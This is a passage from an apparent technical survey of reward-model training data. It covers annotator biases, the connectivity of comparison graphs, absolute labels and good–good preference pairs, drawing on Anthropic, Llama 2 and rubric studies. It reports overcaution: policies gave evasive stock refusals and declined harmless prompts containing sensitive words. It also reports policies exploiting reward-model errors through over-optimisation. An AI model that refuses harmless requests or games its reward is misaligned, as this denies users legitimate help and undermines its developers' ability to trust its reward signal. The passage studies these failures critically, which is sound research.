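Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference seem to have leaned towards the second response when the two were similar. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Of that 5.1-point gap, 3.7 points came from "slightly better" labels. The second response received 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but it isn't obvious why that would mainly affect the slight preferences. A position bias is also less dangerous than a length bias, because a reward model's input reveals the length of a response but not the order in which annotators saw it. If the order is random, position bias only adds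 noise to the labels.

*JudgmentBench* provides the most direct test of the effect of length. In the original comparisons, the better document was nearly always the longer one. Yang and colleagues rewrote the worse document in each pair to make it longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these new pairs. The win rate of "excellent" documents fell from 74.4% to 42.8% against "intermediate" ones, and from 64.2% to 45.0% against "good" ones.

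If length counts equally in both directions, being longer was worth about 0.7 score units against "intermediate" documents and 0.4 against "good" ones. The remaining quality gaps were only about 0.4 and 0.2. The comparison with "good" documents is thus close to the worked example, with a gap of 0.2 and a win rate of 45%. Length did not appear to matter less when the gap was wider, although both gaps are small and the estimates are rough. The effect may not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more issues and the rewriting may have improved the worse documents in other ways.

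A real bias can vary with the size of the difference between the responses. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong.

### Length, formatting and tone in reward models

In preference datasets, the chosen response is more often the longer one. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always picking the longer response matches about 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and a similar share in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. The effect is modest, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length alone could not effectively separate chosen responses from rejected ones. But a policy can write a longer answer to any prompt, so it can exploit even a small bonus for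 length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length. It also cites a finding that balancing the data for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five finished reward models for such biases. They took wrong and correct answers to school mathematics problems, both usually under 200 words, and had a language model lengthen the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did not reliably score correct answers above wrong ones at the normal lengths, but usually did once the correct answers were lengthened. Several newer reward models instead penalised the lengthened answers. Their developers had curated the training data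 to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The same team found that reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The reward models also favoured or penalised responses for resembling the style of particular language models. The evidence on formatting is mostly about annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree over lists and headings.

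*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three AI models to grade how much each response validated the user. In all three preference datasets it covers, the chosen responses validated the user more on average than the rejected ones, whichever model did the grading. The graders agreed with one another only moderately at best and found no difference in 40–46% of pairs.

A confident tone can also hide mistakes. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored a fluent account of American elections with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people gave little weight to factual errors in their overall ratings, and suggests that annotators may form a first impression that influences the rest of their judgement.

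None of these studies shows that close pairs caused the biases. They measure a skew across a whole dataset or a preference in a finished reward model, so linking the biases to how annotators break ties is an inference. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, says only that annotators "may unconsciously associate" length with quality. To test the link, researchers would have to train separate reward models on close pairs and on wide pairs with the same differences in length, and compare how much each model rewards length.

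Wide pairs could well be part of the cause. In *JudgmentBench*'s original comparisons, the better document was the longer one 99.3% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs like these could learn to reward length even if every label were accurate.

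## What goes unlearned when comparisons stay within one quality level

If annotators compare good responses only with good ones and bad responses only with bad ones, even perfectly accurate labels provide no direct evidence of which group is better or by how much.

### Four answers and a missing link

Of the four answers to the Everest question, A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. Suppose 20 annotators compare A with B and 15 choose A, and another 20 compare C with D and 15 choose C. The best fit then scores A about 1.1 above B and C about 1.1 above D. The table below keeps the scores of C and D fixed and raises or lowers those of A and B by the same amount.

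| Shift of A and B | A | B | C | D | Loss on the 40 labels within groups | Loss on 20 labels for B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| 0 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| −5 | −0.6 | −1.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 22.5 | 51.6 |

The loss within the groups is the same in every row, even the last, where both wrong answers score above both correct ones. The final column adds labels from 20 annotators who compare B with C, 18 of whom choose B. With these labels, the loss is lowest when B scores ln 9, or 2.2, above C. This also lets the model predict preferences between answers that nobody compared. A now scores 4.4 above D, so the model predicts that 99% of annotators would prefer A.

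Statisticians treat the responses as points in a graph and draw a line between any two that someone has compared. *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the classical condition that the comparisons determine all score differences if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons leads from any response to any other. If the graph is disconnected, all the scores in each separate part can shift by a constant independently of the other parts, and *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that fixing the scores takes one extra condition per part.

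Even a connected graph doesn't guarantee finite score gaps. The gap between B and C in the example is finite because two of the 20 annotators preferred C, the wrong answer. If all 20 had chosen B, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it. Fang and colleagues give the condition for finite gaps. However the responses are split into two sets, each set must contain a response that has beaten one from the other set. A unanimous good–bad comparison therefore shows which response is better but not by how much, unless the developer adds a penalty on large scores.

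### How strong the links must be

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, analyse connected graphs by treating them as electrical networks. Each label acts as a wire between two responses, with conductance equal to its information about their score difference, $p(1-p)$, so pairs with close scores conduct best. The error in an estimated score difference depends on the effective resistance between the two responses, which is high if only a long or thin chain connects them. Their error bound also has a second term that depends on how well connected the graph is as a whole. When that term is small, the standard error is roughly the square root of the resistance.

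In the Everest example, the 20 labels on B against C give a standard error of 0.75 for the gap between those two answers. Another 20 labels on the same pair would reduce it to 0.53. If annotators compared A with D for those extra 20 labels instead, the error would fall only to 0.70, because almost everyone would choose A. The most informative comparison between the good and bad groups is therefore between the two closest answers, the worst acceptable one and the best unacceptable one.

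A small share of good–bad pairs can be enough to rank good responses above bad ones with some confidence. Suppose there are 50 good responses with equal scores and 50 bad ones that all score 2.2 lower, and annotators compare every pair within each group once. Those 2,450 labels give a standard error of 0.40 for the difference between two good responses, but no information about the gap between the groups. If ten annotators then compare the same good response with the same bad one, the standard error for a typical good–bad difference is 1.2. It falls to 0.61 if annotators instead add 50 labels, each comparing a different good response with a different bad one. Those 50 labels make up about 2% of the total.

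*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) works out how the total squared error grows with the number of items $d$, given $n$ labels. If annotators compare every item with every other, the error grows as $d^2/n$. It grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ for a "barbell", two fully compared groups with a single link between them, and for a path, in which annotators compare each item only with the next one along. A dataset that matched every response only with its nearest neighbours in quality would look much like a path, so it would also leave the ends of the scale poorly connected.

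In the opposite design, every comparison crosses between two groups, and the error again grows only as $d^2/n$. In this theory, only the cross-group comparisons are necessary. However, these rates assume a limited range of true scores, and they leave out constants that get worse as the range widens. The bound that Han and colleagues prove grows exponentially with the range. If the good responses are so much better that nobody ever picks a bad one, comparing across the groups won't reveal which good response is best.

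*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) finds that its estimators still work without comparisons between groups if items are assigned to the groups at random. Each group is then a fair sample of the whole, so a response that beats most of its own group would probably beat most of the other group too. Groups sorted by quality are far from random, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

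### What a neural network infers from shared features

Nearly every reward-model dataset fails the connectivity standard. Each response usually appears in only one pair, so the graph consists of isolated pairs, with no line connecting responses to different prompts. If each response's score were fitted separately, nothing would link the scores in one pair to those in another, even among the good–bad pairs.

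Reward models work anyway because different responses share features. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network's scores approach the true ones up to a constant. A network therefore extrapolates the distance between groups from whatever features the comparisons have trained it to score highly.

Suppose a simple reward model represents each Everest answer with two features. The first is 1 if the temperature is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second is 1 for a sound explanation, 0 for no explanation and −1 for a false one.

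| | Right temperature | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 |

A and B differ only in their explanations, and so do C and D. Both comparisons therefore train the model to score sound explanations higher, but neither trains it to score the right temperature higher. If the weight on temperature starts at zero, it stays there, and "About 71 °C" gets the same score as "100 °C". Adding a labeled comparison between B and C would fix this. So would adding a comparison between a right and a wrong answer to another question, provided that the network represents correctness in the same way for both questions.

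A model can also extrapolate wrongly. From many good–good pairs like A over B, a cruder model might learn that answers containing "because" are better, and then rank D, which is wrong and explains why at length, above B. Training on the bad–bad pair C over D would counter this, because the preferred answer in that pair has no explanation.

Real reward models do seem to learn something about absolute quality from pairs. In *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on a family of language models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rate responses from 1 to 7, with three ratings for each. The average reward-model score rose with the human rating on both helpfulness and safety prompts, and the team concluded that the scores could serve as an absolute measure even though the models were trained with a pairwise loss. But the training data contained many good–bad pairs, and the safety reward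 model also learned from absolute labels.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether scores are comparable between prompts, which the loss doesn't require. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest across all the prompts. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83. Three reward models trained on pairs each selected responses that averaged between 3.20 and 3.27.

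The researchers then took each reward model's average score on separately generated answers to a prompt and subtracted it from the scores of the responses to that prompt. This removes differences in average score between prompts but keeps the ranking of responses within each prompt. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so the prompt-level part of the scores had contained information about quality. The test doesn't show what happens when the training data contain no good–bad pairs, and relying on extrapolation in that case would be risky.

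### Anthropic's red-team data

Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data are the best-known example of a dataset that covered only part of the quality range. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with a language model and choose between two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest response, while in the red-teaming task they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The conversation then continued from the chosen response.

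This reversal makes no difference for a single pair, because "X is more harmful than Y" and "Y is less harmful than X" are the same label, and a developer can swap the chosen and rejected responses before training. But it did change what the workers saw next. Each choice steered the conversation towards better responses in the helpfulness task and worse ones in the red-teaming task, so from the second turn of red-teaming on, the model was continuing a conversation that had already gone wrong. The team did this deliberately, to explore how far people could trick the model.

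As a result, the reward model was trained on many examples of bad behaviour but, after the first turn, never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. Bai and colleagues write that the dataset "only tells models what *not* to do". The source of the responses may have made this worse. About 42,000 of the roughly 44,000 red-team comparisons used responses from the project's first model. None used responses from the later policies trained by reinforcement learning, which supplied 22,000 of the helpfulness comparisons.

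Many of the policies trained at this stage were evasive and gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. A policy could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that". Consistent with this, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside their range. Bai and colleagues conclude that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

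*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says its researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a policy that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Such a reply and a flat refusal are both harmless, so choosing between them is a good–good comparison. More good–bad pairs would have confirmed that refusing is better than helping with a bank robbery, but they could not have taught the reward model to prefer one way of refusing over another.

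The team partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future data, they planned to have workers choose the best available response to a harmful request, and they advised others to do the same. Choosing the better response gives a label equivalent to choosing the worse one, so this remedy has to work by keeping the conversation on a better course. The policy must sometimes write a skilled reply, because workers can't choose one that never appears. The task is also awkward, and in early trials workers who had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

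### Safe and unsafe responses in Llama 2

Meta's safety data for Llama 2 make it possible to see more precisely what a reward model can and can't learn from comparisons within one level, because annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so more than four-fifths of the pairs compared responses at the same safety level. Meta left out any pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

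Touvron and colleagues trained one safety reward model on the comparisons alone and another with an added loss on each response's own safety label.

| Test on Meta's safety data | Comparisons only | With safety labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safe over unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses with a score below zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |

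The model trained on comparisons alone put the safe response first 93% of the time, but the level of its scores was off, with 27% of unsafe responses scoring above zero. Adding the safety labels raised the share of unsafe responses it caught by more than 17 percentage points, but improved its ordering of safe and unsafe responses by only 1.3 points.

Part of that gain comes from where zero lies. The first model's zero is arbitrary, and subtracting a constant from all its scores would also have caught more unsafe responses. It would have flagged more safe ones too, and the comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate. The safety labels clearly gave zero a meaning, but they may not have separated safe from unsafe responses much better, since pair accuracy rose only slightly.

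The added labels barely changed accuracy within a level, as one would expect. The safety loss pushes both scores up when both responses are safe and down when both are unsafe, so it doesn't train the model to tell which of the two is better.

Accuracy of 56–60% on same-level pairs mostly shows that their labels are hard to predict, not that the pairs are useless. Small quality gaps could explain the low accuracy as well as the shared level could. On the same test data, the safety model was 94.3% accurate when annotators called one response "significantly better" and 55.3% accurate when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. The results don't show how strongly annotators felt about the pairs of each type, and they include no model trained without same-level pairs.

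The team trained its final safety model on 90% safety data, including Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and 10% helpfulness data. They found that the helpfulness data did improve accuracy, especially on pairs where both responses were safe, although they give no figure. This is probably because two safe responses often differ mainly in helpfulness, which safety comparisons teach little about.

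A safety label doesn't prevent evasiveness either, since a blunt refusal and a thoughtful one are equally safe. The more safety data Touvron and colleagues used to train their policy, the more cautious it became about harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

### Absolute labels as anchors

Llama 2's added loss is an example of a general remedy, which is to tell the reward model something about each response by itself. Let $s$ be +1 for an acceptable response and −1 for an unacceptable one. A standard way to use this label is to add the following term for every response:

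$$\text{label loss} = -\ln\sigma(s\,r).$$

The term is small when acceptable responses score well above zero and unacceptable ones well below it. If the Everest answers A, B, C and D score 2.2, 1.1, −1.1 and −2.2, their four label losses add up to 0.8. Lowering A and B by 5 leaves the loss on the comparisons within each group unchanged but raises the total label loss to 7.2, so the label term constrains the offset between the two groups.

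The label loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison with an imaginary response that scores zero. An acceptable response beats it and an unacceptable one loses to it. Labelling every response therefore links them all to one reference point, so the comparison graph is connected even if annotators never compare a good response with a bad one. These links form a star, which, according to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, achieves the same $d^2/n$ rate as comparing every pair.

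Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds this idea into a separate cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. With $s$ now +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\ln\sigma(c_{\text{worse}}-c_{\text{better}})-\ln\sigma(s_{\text{worse}}\,c_{\text{worse}})-\ln\sigma(s_{\text{better}}\,c_{\text{better}}).$$

The first term trains the cost model to identify the more harmful response, and the other two set the boundary between harmless and harmful at zero. The policy then maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. This limit would be meaningless if the cost model's zero point were arbitrary.

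Developers can also use finer ratings than safe and unsafe. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the error of a reward model trained on ratings into two parts. The first is its error on the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second is the gap between its average score for the prompt and the average human rating. They trained one version with both parts, one without the second part, and one with the averages shuffled between prompts. All three versions used the same four responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts.

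On 1,123 new prompts, they again kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses. With a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, the reward model trained on correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model trained without averages, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model trained on shuffled averages. A smaller base model gave similar results. Training on the correct averages slightly lowered accuracy within prompts, from 76.1% to 75.3%, so the reward model that best ranked responses to the same prompt was not the best at choosing responses from the whole pool.

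This matters for filtering a dataset, but less for training a policy, which depends only on the differences between responses to the same prompt. In a related experiment on HelpSteer2, correct averages improved selection across prompts by 0.078 points over shuffled ones. When the reward models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the advantage was 0.021 points, and its confidence interval included zero. Absolute labels should matter more to the policy when the free constant lies between good and bad answers to the same prompt, as in the Everest example, but this experiment doesn't test that case.

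Ratings are also harder to collect than comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports an experiment with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing platform. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to give numerical answers or to compare two items. Numerical answers took longer in all seven tasks. When the researchers converted them into comparisons, the results had more errors than direct comparisons in six of the seven. When workers judged what share of a box a circle filled, the error rate was 17% with numbers and 6% with comparisons, and the median times were 181 and 98 seconds. Some people also rate more generously than others.

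A coarse absolute label avoids some of these problems. Annotators only have to decide whether a response is acceptable, not whether it deserves a 6 or a 7, and they can leave finer distinctions to comparisons. They will still disagree about responses near the pass mark.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could also connect the graph by comparing responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss works the same way for these pairs, and Sun and colleagues found no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt. They prove that, on average, two randomly chosen responses to different prompts differ at least as much in reward as two responses to the same prompt. Annotators should therefore make fewer mistakes on cross-prompt pairs, which Sun and colleagues also prove for symmetric, single-peaked distributions of quality.

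In one experiment, each reward model was trained on 40,000 simulated annotations of responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each reward model then selected one of 500 responses to each test prompt as the best. Those trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts selected better responses than those trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

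Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each training prompt and built two artificial datasets from them. The first paired the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, which were close in quality. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve on the base model's responses, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. The second paired the best response to each prompt with the worst, and there comparing across prompts helped less but did no evident harm. Ordinary random pairs had score gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem may be common in practice.

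The benefit probably came at least as much from the wider gaps as from the links between prompts, since choosing the best of 500 answers to one prompt doesn't require scores that are comparable between prompts. The experiment also used an existing reward model as the annotator and treated its scores as correct across prompts. A reward model can compare a poem with a tax calculation by subtracting one score from the other. A person would first have to decide what would make one better than the other, and their choice might depend more on which prompt interested them than on the quality of the responses.

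## Comparisons between two good responses

As a policy improves, it produces more good responses, so more of the new preference pairs compare two good responses. Annotators find many of these pairs hard to label, and reward models are less accurate on them. But a well-trained policy rarely produces bad responses, so a reward model mostly has to distinguish between good ones.

### Accuracy at the top of the range

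Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: telling sophisticated responses apart may take a more capable model, the training data contained few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores.

The similar scores alone would explain part of the drop. If quality followed a normal distribution, the average gap between two responses from the top tenth would be 39% of the average gap between two responses from the whole range. Two responses from the bottom tenth would be just as close, so the result doesn't show that good–good pairs are harder to judge than bad–bad pairs with the same gap.

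The team also tested its final reward model on data from three stages of the project. In the first stage, the responses came from an early language model. In the second, the same model wrote several responses, usually 16, and an early reward model picked the one to show. In the third, the responses came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Average scores on the helpfulness data rose from each stage to the next, while accuracy fell from 74% to 70% and then 67%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model would have these accuracies if every pair had a gap of 1.05 in the first stage, 0.85 in the second and 0.71 in the third. A modest narrowing of the gaps could therefore explain the whole decline.

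The gap in quality between paired responses narrowed while Meta was developing Llama 2. Annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response in each pair. Over 14 weekly batches, the share of "negligibly better" or unsure labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Meta's team attributes this to the improving policy, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses. The prompts also got harder over this period, but evidently not enough to keep the responses far apart in quality.

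A shift toward closer pairs lowers a reward model's average accuracy even if the model gets no worse. On Meta's helpfulness data, the final model was 80.7% accurate when annotators called one response significantly better and 54.7% accurate when their preference was weakest. Meta's team wrote that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy, but reported no experiment to support this. Anthropic's researchers were more worried about pairs that are close in quality.

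### Fresh comparisons from better policies

Bai and colleagues found evidence that high reward model scores can be unreliable. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, so the policy had begun to exploit errors in the first model that the second didn't share.

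Crowdworkers' preferences showed a similar pattern. The policies improved during training, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted. Part of the gap arose simply because the scores came from existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held new ones.

The team believed that the reward models lacked data on high-scoring responses, so they tried to collect it through what they call iterated online training. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the combined data. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

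Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the new data. But its reward model was trained on about 20% more data, and the team had also improved the training settings. They therefore ran a fairer test with two datasets of the same size, both limited to helpfulness. One had about 44,000 comparisons from the early language model, and the other had about 15,000 from each of the three stages. With identical settings, crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

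This is good evidence for collecting comparisons from newer policies, but weaker evidence for good–good pairs as such. The newer responses were better, but they were also more like what the final policy would write, which helps a reward model whatever their quality. The two policies were also trained on different prompts, since each run took some of its prompts from its own comparisons. The crowdworkers had probably become more skilled too. A third of the successful mixture came from the early model, so the test doesn't show how well good–good pairs work alone.

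### Where an optimised policy takes its samples

There is a mathematical argument for concentrating on the best responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the policy favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

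Their theorem makes the simplifying assumption that training reaches this optimum exactly. It also assumes that, for every prompt, the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which amounts to measuring quality by percentile. Finally, it assumes that the reward model's score depends only on true quality, through some function $f$, and that the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model can therefore put responses in the wrong order, but it can't change the overall distribution of scores.

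Under these assumptions, the KL divergence from the starting policy depends on $\beta$ and not on $f$. A good and a bad reward model move the policy equally far, which makes them easy to compare. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is a weighted average of true quality over all possible scores $s$:

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(s)\,q(s)\,ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}.$$

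Here $q$, the inverse of $f$, gives the true quality of a response that scores $s$. The weight $w(s)$ grows exponentially with the score, so when $\beta$ is small, responses with scores near 1 have by far the largest weights.

To see how much weight, take the tenth of the starting policy's responses with the highest scores. After training, their share of the policy's samples is

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}-e^{0.9/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta}-1}.$$

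The policy gives the top tenth of responses 63% of its probability at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.02$. The bottom tenth receives less than 0.01% in both cases. The policy wins as often as picking the best of nine responses when $\beta = 0.1$, and the best of 49 when $\beta = 0.02$.

The table gives the win rate when the reward model ranks every response correctly, when it reverses only the order within the top tenth, and when it reverses only the order below the top tenth.

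| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Samples from top tenth | Win rate, all correct | Win rate, top tenth reversed | Win rate, lower nine-tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 46.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 99.3% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% |
| 0.005 | 4.30 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |

Reversing the order of the top tenth of responses lowers the win rate by only one percentage point under light optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$), but by six at $\beta = 0.02$ and nine at $\beta = 0.005$. With this reversal, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% near $\beta = 0.04$ and then declines towards 90% as $\beta$ falls further, although the reward model's average score continues to rise. This over-optimisation comes entirely from confusing excellent responses with very good ones. Reversing the bottom tenth instead would lower the win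 rate at $\beta = 0.1$ by about 0.0001 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurately ranking the best responses is enough to guide reinforcement learning, but this holds only when optimisation is strong. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that ranks the top tenth of responses perfectly and the rest in reverse order achieves a win rate of 64%, compared with 90% for a fully correct model, because more than a third of the samples still come from the lower nine-tenths.

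The theorem also doesn't imply that good–good comparisons are more important than good–bad ones. The exponential weight falls on responses with high scores, whatever their true quality. If the reward model swapped the top tenth with the bottom tenth, so that the worst responses scored highest, the win rate would be 33% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 9% at $\beta = 0.02$. That is much worse than mixing up the order of the best responses. The order of the good responses determines how far the policy can improve only once the reward model keeps bad responses out of the top scores.

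The top tenth of the starting policy's responses are not necessarily good either. If the policy nearly always gets a problem wrong, most of the top tenth will be wrong too. The argument supports good–good pairs for prompts that the policy already handles well.

### Rubrics refined with good and great pairs

Very good responses are rare among a policy's own samples, so a developer who wants to compare them may have to get them from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues worried that an ordinary reward model trained on these responses would learn the stronger model's mannerisms rather than what makes its answers good, so they used written rubrics. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

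GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two responses and revised the rubric to capture their differences. In one example, the prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics. Each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric also gave credit for calling for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

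The experiment compared "good" pairs, written by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In other versions, GPT-4.1 revised the rubric four times, each time using the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. One of these versions drew its responses from 16 leading models to make them more varied. The team used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, and measured how often it beat Qwen3-8B, which Qwen's developers had already trained to reason and follow instructions.

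| Pairs used to revise the rubric | General, filtered prompts | General, LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great and varied pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The fairest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, since the number of pairs is the same. Using the great pair instead of the good one raised the win rate by 3 to 4 percentage points in three of the four columns and by 0.3 in the other. With 1,000 test prompts, as in the general and medical tests, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of up to about 2 points. No single column is therefore decisive, but the great pair had the higher win rate in all four. The larger gains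 from four pairs could come from the quality of the responses or just from their number.

Better pairs also delayed over-optimisation. In longer training runs on medicine and finance, policies trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics revised once, improved early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with four great and varied pairs kept their gains much longer. This fits the theorem that mistakes about the best responses matter more as optimisation continues.

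Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, to rule out disagreements between the source of the rubrics and the judge. The win rates therefore measure how often GPT-4.1 prefers the policy's responses, and the same preferences may have shaped the criteria. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is a more independent check because experts wrote its criteria. The policy scored 0.300 with the first rubrics, 0.291 after one good pair, 0.316 after one great pair and 0.351 after four great and varied pairs. Scores on a financial benchmark also rose with the great pairs but barely changed with one good pair.

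To find out where the rubrics had improved, the team tested how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice between two responses. High-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Pairs used to revise the rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
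| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Four great pairs improved accuracy by 8.9 points on the high-reward pairs but only 2.7 on the low-reward ones. One good pair did slightly better than one great pair on the low-reward responses, but the difference is too small to mean much. The high-reward accuracies are all below 50% because two strong responses often meet the same criteria, and the team counted ties as mistakes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties, which would raise accuracy even if the new criteria were right only half the time.

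These experiments show that pairs of great responses work better than pairs of good ones, but none includes bad–bad or good–bad pairs, so they don't test whether same-quality pairs work better than mixed ones. They also use rubrics, which start with criteria that already penalise wrong answers, and a single pair can add a criterion that applies to every response to that prompt. A Bradley–Terry model has to learn from its labels both to penalise wrong answers and to apply such a criterion across responses.

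In a smaller experiment, the team did train ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, using medical prompts and labels from GPT-4.1. The results were much less favourable to great pairs.

| Source of the training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Replacing the policy's own responses with better ones from Gemini made the reward model a worse guide. We would expect this if a reward model trained only on comparisons between excellent responses scored ordinary ones unreliably. Gemini's unfamiliar style could also explain the result, because the new responses differed from the policy's in both quality and source.

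Adding the Gemini pairs to the policy's own pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 prefers. Doubling the dataset to about 10,000 pairs could also explain the higher win rate, but not the unchanged HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have trained Bradley–Terry models successfully on other models' responses, but with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

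### When two answers are equally good

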